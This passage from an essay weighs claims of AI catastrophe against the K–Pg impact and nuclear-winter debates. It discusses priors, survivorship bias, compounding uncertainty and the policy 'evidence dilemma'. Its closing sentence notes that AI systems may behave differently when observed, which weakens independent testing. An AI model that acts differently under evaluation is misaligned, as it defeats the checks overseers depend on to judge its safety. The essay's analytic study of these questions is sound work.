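The last of the six lessons is that a low prior justifies demanding strong evidence but not giving up the search for it. Few geologists looked for craters while most of them thought impacts improbable. Freitas-Groff's higher average implies odds of about 18,500 to 1 against an AI extinction. Starting from those odds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability to only about half of one per cent, but a second, independent piece of equal strength would raise it to about 35 per cent.

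However, most strange claims with low priors are false, and nobody can investigate them all. The threat of extinction makes this problem worse, because if the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. The geologists' prior also had evidence behind it, because astronomers could count asteroids. There is no similar count for AI, so two careful people can start with probabilities that differ a thousandfold, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

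### What has no counterpart in the rocks

The impact had already happened and its traces stayed in place, so three laboratories could date the same Haitian glass over more than twenty years and check each other's results. But AI systems change while people study them. By the time several groups have repeated an experiment, the company may have replaced the model, and the old result may not hold for the new one.

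Geologists could also demand more evidence of an impact from 1980 to the mid-1990s with no harm beyond some angry disputes and damaged careers. Claims of AI catastrophe are forecasts, so the most conclusive evidence for them would come too late to be of use. Predicting an asteroid's course doesn't change it unless people deflect the asteroid, but an alarming forecast about AI may prove wrong because it led governments or developers to act.

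Many AI experts work for companies that stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on whether AI is judged dangerous. Geologists had reputations and grants at stake, but no company's value depended on the age of a crater. Nielsen thinks it "too glib" to blame the disagreement about AI on self-interest, since many worried researchers have given up fortunes and sceptics also want to stay alive. But the same companies build the systems, run many of the tests and decide what to publish, so outsiders have good reason to want their own results.

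The choice of this case is also biased, since people study the K–Pg debate because the bold idea won. Suppose experts reject 100 bold claims about catastrophes and five turn out to be true. The experts were right 95 times, but most of the books will be about the other five. A reader of those books might conclude that resistance from experts is a sign of truth. Yet experts also resisted the hypotheses of a Younger Dryas impact and a companion star to the Sun, with good reason. We can therefore use the K–Pg case to learn what good evidence looks like, but not to estimate how often alarming claims are correct.

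### The catastrophes nobody records

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described another bias, which affects the record of catastrophes itself. It is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because it can exist only where someone survived to collect it. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period, and Q the chance that observers are still around afterwards if it does. Among the worlds that have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

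PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this comes to:

0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9 per cent

Observers who judge by their own past could think that catastrophes they were unlikely to survive are more than five times rarer than they are. If the chance of survival were zero, no observer would find such a catastrophe in their past. Geologists could find the iridium from the K–Pg impact only because the ancestors of today's mammals lived through it. Craters on the Moon help correct for this bias because they would remain whether or not anyone on Earth survived.

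The effect weakens one common argument for calm, that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. Stuart Russell lists this claim among the arguments he thinks hardly merit a reply. Nobody could find a human extinction in humanity's past, so its absence is not reassuring. But smaller disasters leave survivors, so the absence of such disasters is real evidence. Survival may also be some evidence that the risk was low. In the example, 55 per cent of worlds keep their observers. Almost all worlds do where such catastrophes are rare, so survival favours the safer kind of world by a likelihood ratio of nearly two. A simpler reason the past provides little evidence about AI is that no system far more capable than people has existed yet.

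### Nuclear winter as a closer precedent

Nuclear winter is the long spell of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. It is a closer precedent for AI than the K–Pg impact, because scientists were forecasting a catastrophe that people might cause and could still prevent. The idea grew partly out of the impact debate. In 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider heard Luis Alvarez lecture on the asteroid and pointed out that the dust would cool the land, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). Richard Turco and others then modelled a hazy atmosphere on a computer to study the dinosaur extinction, and realised that dust from nuclear explosions might have similar effects. Brian Toon, who had corrected the Berkeley team's estimate of how long the darkness lasted, recalls in the Future of Life Institute's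 *Brian Toon on nuclear winter, asteroids, volcanos and the future of humanity* taking up the asteroid problem at about the same time.

Smoke turned out to matter more than dust. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded that a nuclear war's effects on climate would probably stay within normal variation. Paul Crutzen and John Birks noticed that the panel had not fully accounted for smoke from burning cities and forests. In 1983 Turco, Toon, the astronomer Carl Sagan and two colleagues calculated that this smoke could cause months or even years of severe cold.

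They announced the result with the open aim of promoting arms control, which affected how other experts received it. Sagan also wrote about it in the popular magazine *Parade*, and Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned World About Nuclear Winter* describes criticism from conservatives who favoured nuclear weapons and from scientists who resented his use of his fame. The physicist Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory called him a "propagandizer". Teller argued that the uncertainties were too great for anyone to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

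The critics were partly right about the first model, which was very simple. Better studies in the mid-1980s still found that a major war would disrupt the climate, but Schneider and a co-author concluded in 1986 that the result would be closer to a ruinous "nuclear fall" than an apocalyptic winter. After the Cold War ended, most people lost interest for nearly two decades.

Newer models have made the forecast more alarming again. From 2007, several of the original researchers and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war between the United States and Russia as well as smaller wars. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews the results. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere would cut world production of the main grains and soybeans by about 12 per cent in the first year.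 A war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes there would cause about 6 billion people to starve. That figure assumes that international trade stops and that each country gives enough food to part of its population and none to the rest, so it is closer to a measure of the food shortage than a prediction of deaths.

Other modelling groups have found similar effects for similar amounts of smoke. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because the modellers choose the amount of smoke. The Berkeley team's estimates of the asteroid's size had the same weakness when they relied on one figure from Krakatoa. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists fires and their emissions, along with how societies would respond, among the least certain parts of the sequence. Nobody knows with much confidence how much of a modern city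 would burn or how much of the smoke would rise too high for rain to wash it out.

The National Academies also warn that uncertainty builds up along a chain of causes. Suppose that a forecast multiplies six quantities and that each might be wrong by a factor of two. If all the errors ran the same way, the answer would be wrong by:

2⁶ = 64 times

If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the combined error would typically be a factor of about 5.5 (2^√6). Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have fewer links, but each link is much more uncertain, because we have no equations for an AI's aims as we do for how smoke affects sunlight.

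Experts still read the evidence differently. Robock and colleagues cite the 2025 study as support for the danger of nuclear winter, while Ross stresses its finding that too much remained uncertain to say what a given war would do. Ross's reading is closer to the study's summary, which does not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. He also reports a long-standing split by employer, in which scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe effects and those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt them. This is a reason for caution about expert opinion on AI, where employers have at least as much at stake, although a scientist's employer does not show which side is right.

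The argument over nuclear winter continues more than forty years after the first forecast, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Robock and colleagues believe that fear of nuclear winter helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to end the arms race. The American Institute of Physics says more cautiously that the warnings probably influenced some policymakers. If the warnings did help prevent a nuclear war, they also prevented the only event that could have confirmed them, and the same would be true of a warning that prevented an AI catastrophe.

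*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, uses nuclear winter to argue that AI is more likely to do harm through uncertain, spreading disruption, such as disinformation and distrust, than through one sudden blow. In *Nuclear winter why study it now* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Toon and Robock consider nuclear war much less predictable than an asteroid, but point out that people, unlike dinosaurs, can avoid causing their own extinction.

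### The evidence dilemma

Officials had to decide about nuclear weapons before scientists agreed on nuclear winter, and they face the same problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains, officials cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little is also risky. Rules made too early may be useless or harmful and hard to undo, but delay may leave people exposed to the danger.

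Geologists never faced this dilemma over the K–Pg boundary, because no decision depended on their answer. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi did face it in 1939, when they were trying to find out whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled, in a remark quoted by the American Institute of Physics, that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Fermi was applying the usual standard for accepting a scientific claim, and Szilard was considering what would happen if they waited and were wrong.

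The two standards can be kept apart with a simple calculation. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and that a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability is at least:

cost / (0.1 × 1,000)

If a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a precaution that prevents it and costs one unit is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. The concerned forecasters of 2023 should therefore support it, since their median forecast was 20 per cent, but the sceptics, whose median was 0.12 per cent, should not. A precaution that costs a hundredth of a unit is worthwhile above 0.01 per cent, so both groups should support it even though they disagree about the risk. These costs are invented, and the method fails if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, because every precaution then looks worthwhile.

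Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also oppose restrictions on AI development. One reader replied that the policies should also work if the risk is high. That objection is fair, because such measures may be far too weak in that case.

The most useful cheap measures also produce evidence. NASA's search for large asteroids, for example, showed officials how much danger remained. Independent testing of AI systems is the nearest equivalent, but its results are harder to trust because AI systems, unlike asteroids, may behave differently when they are being observed.
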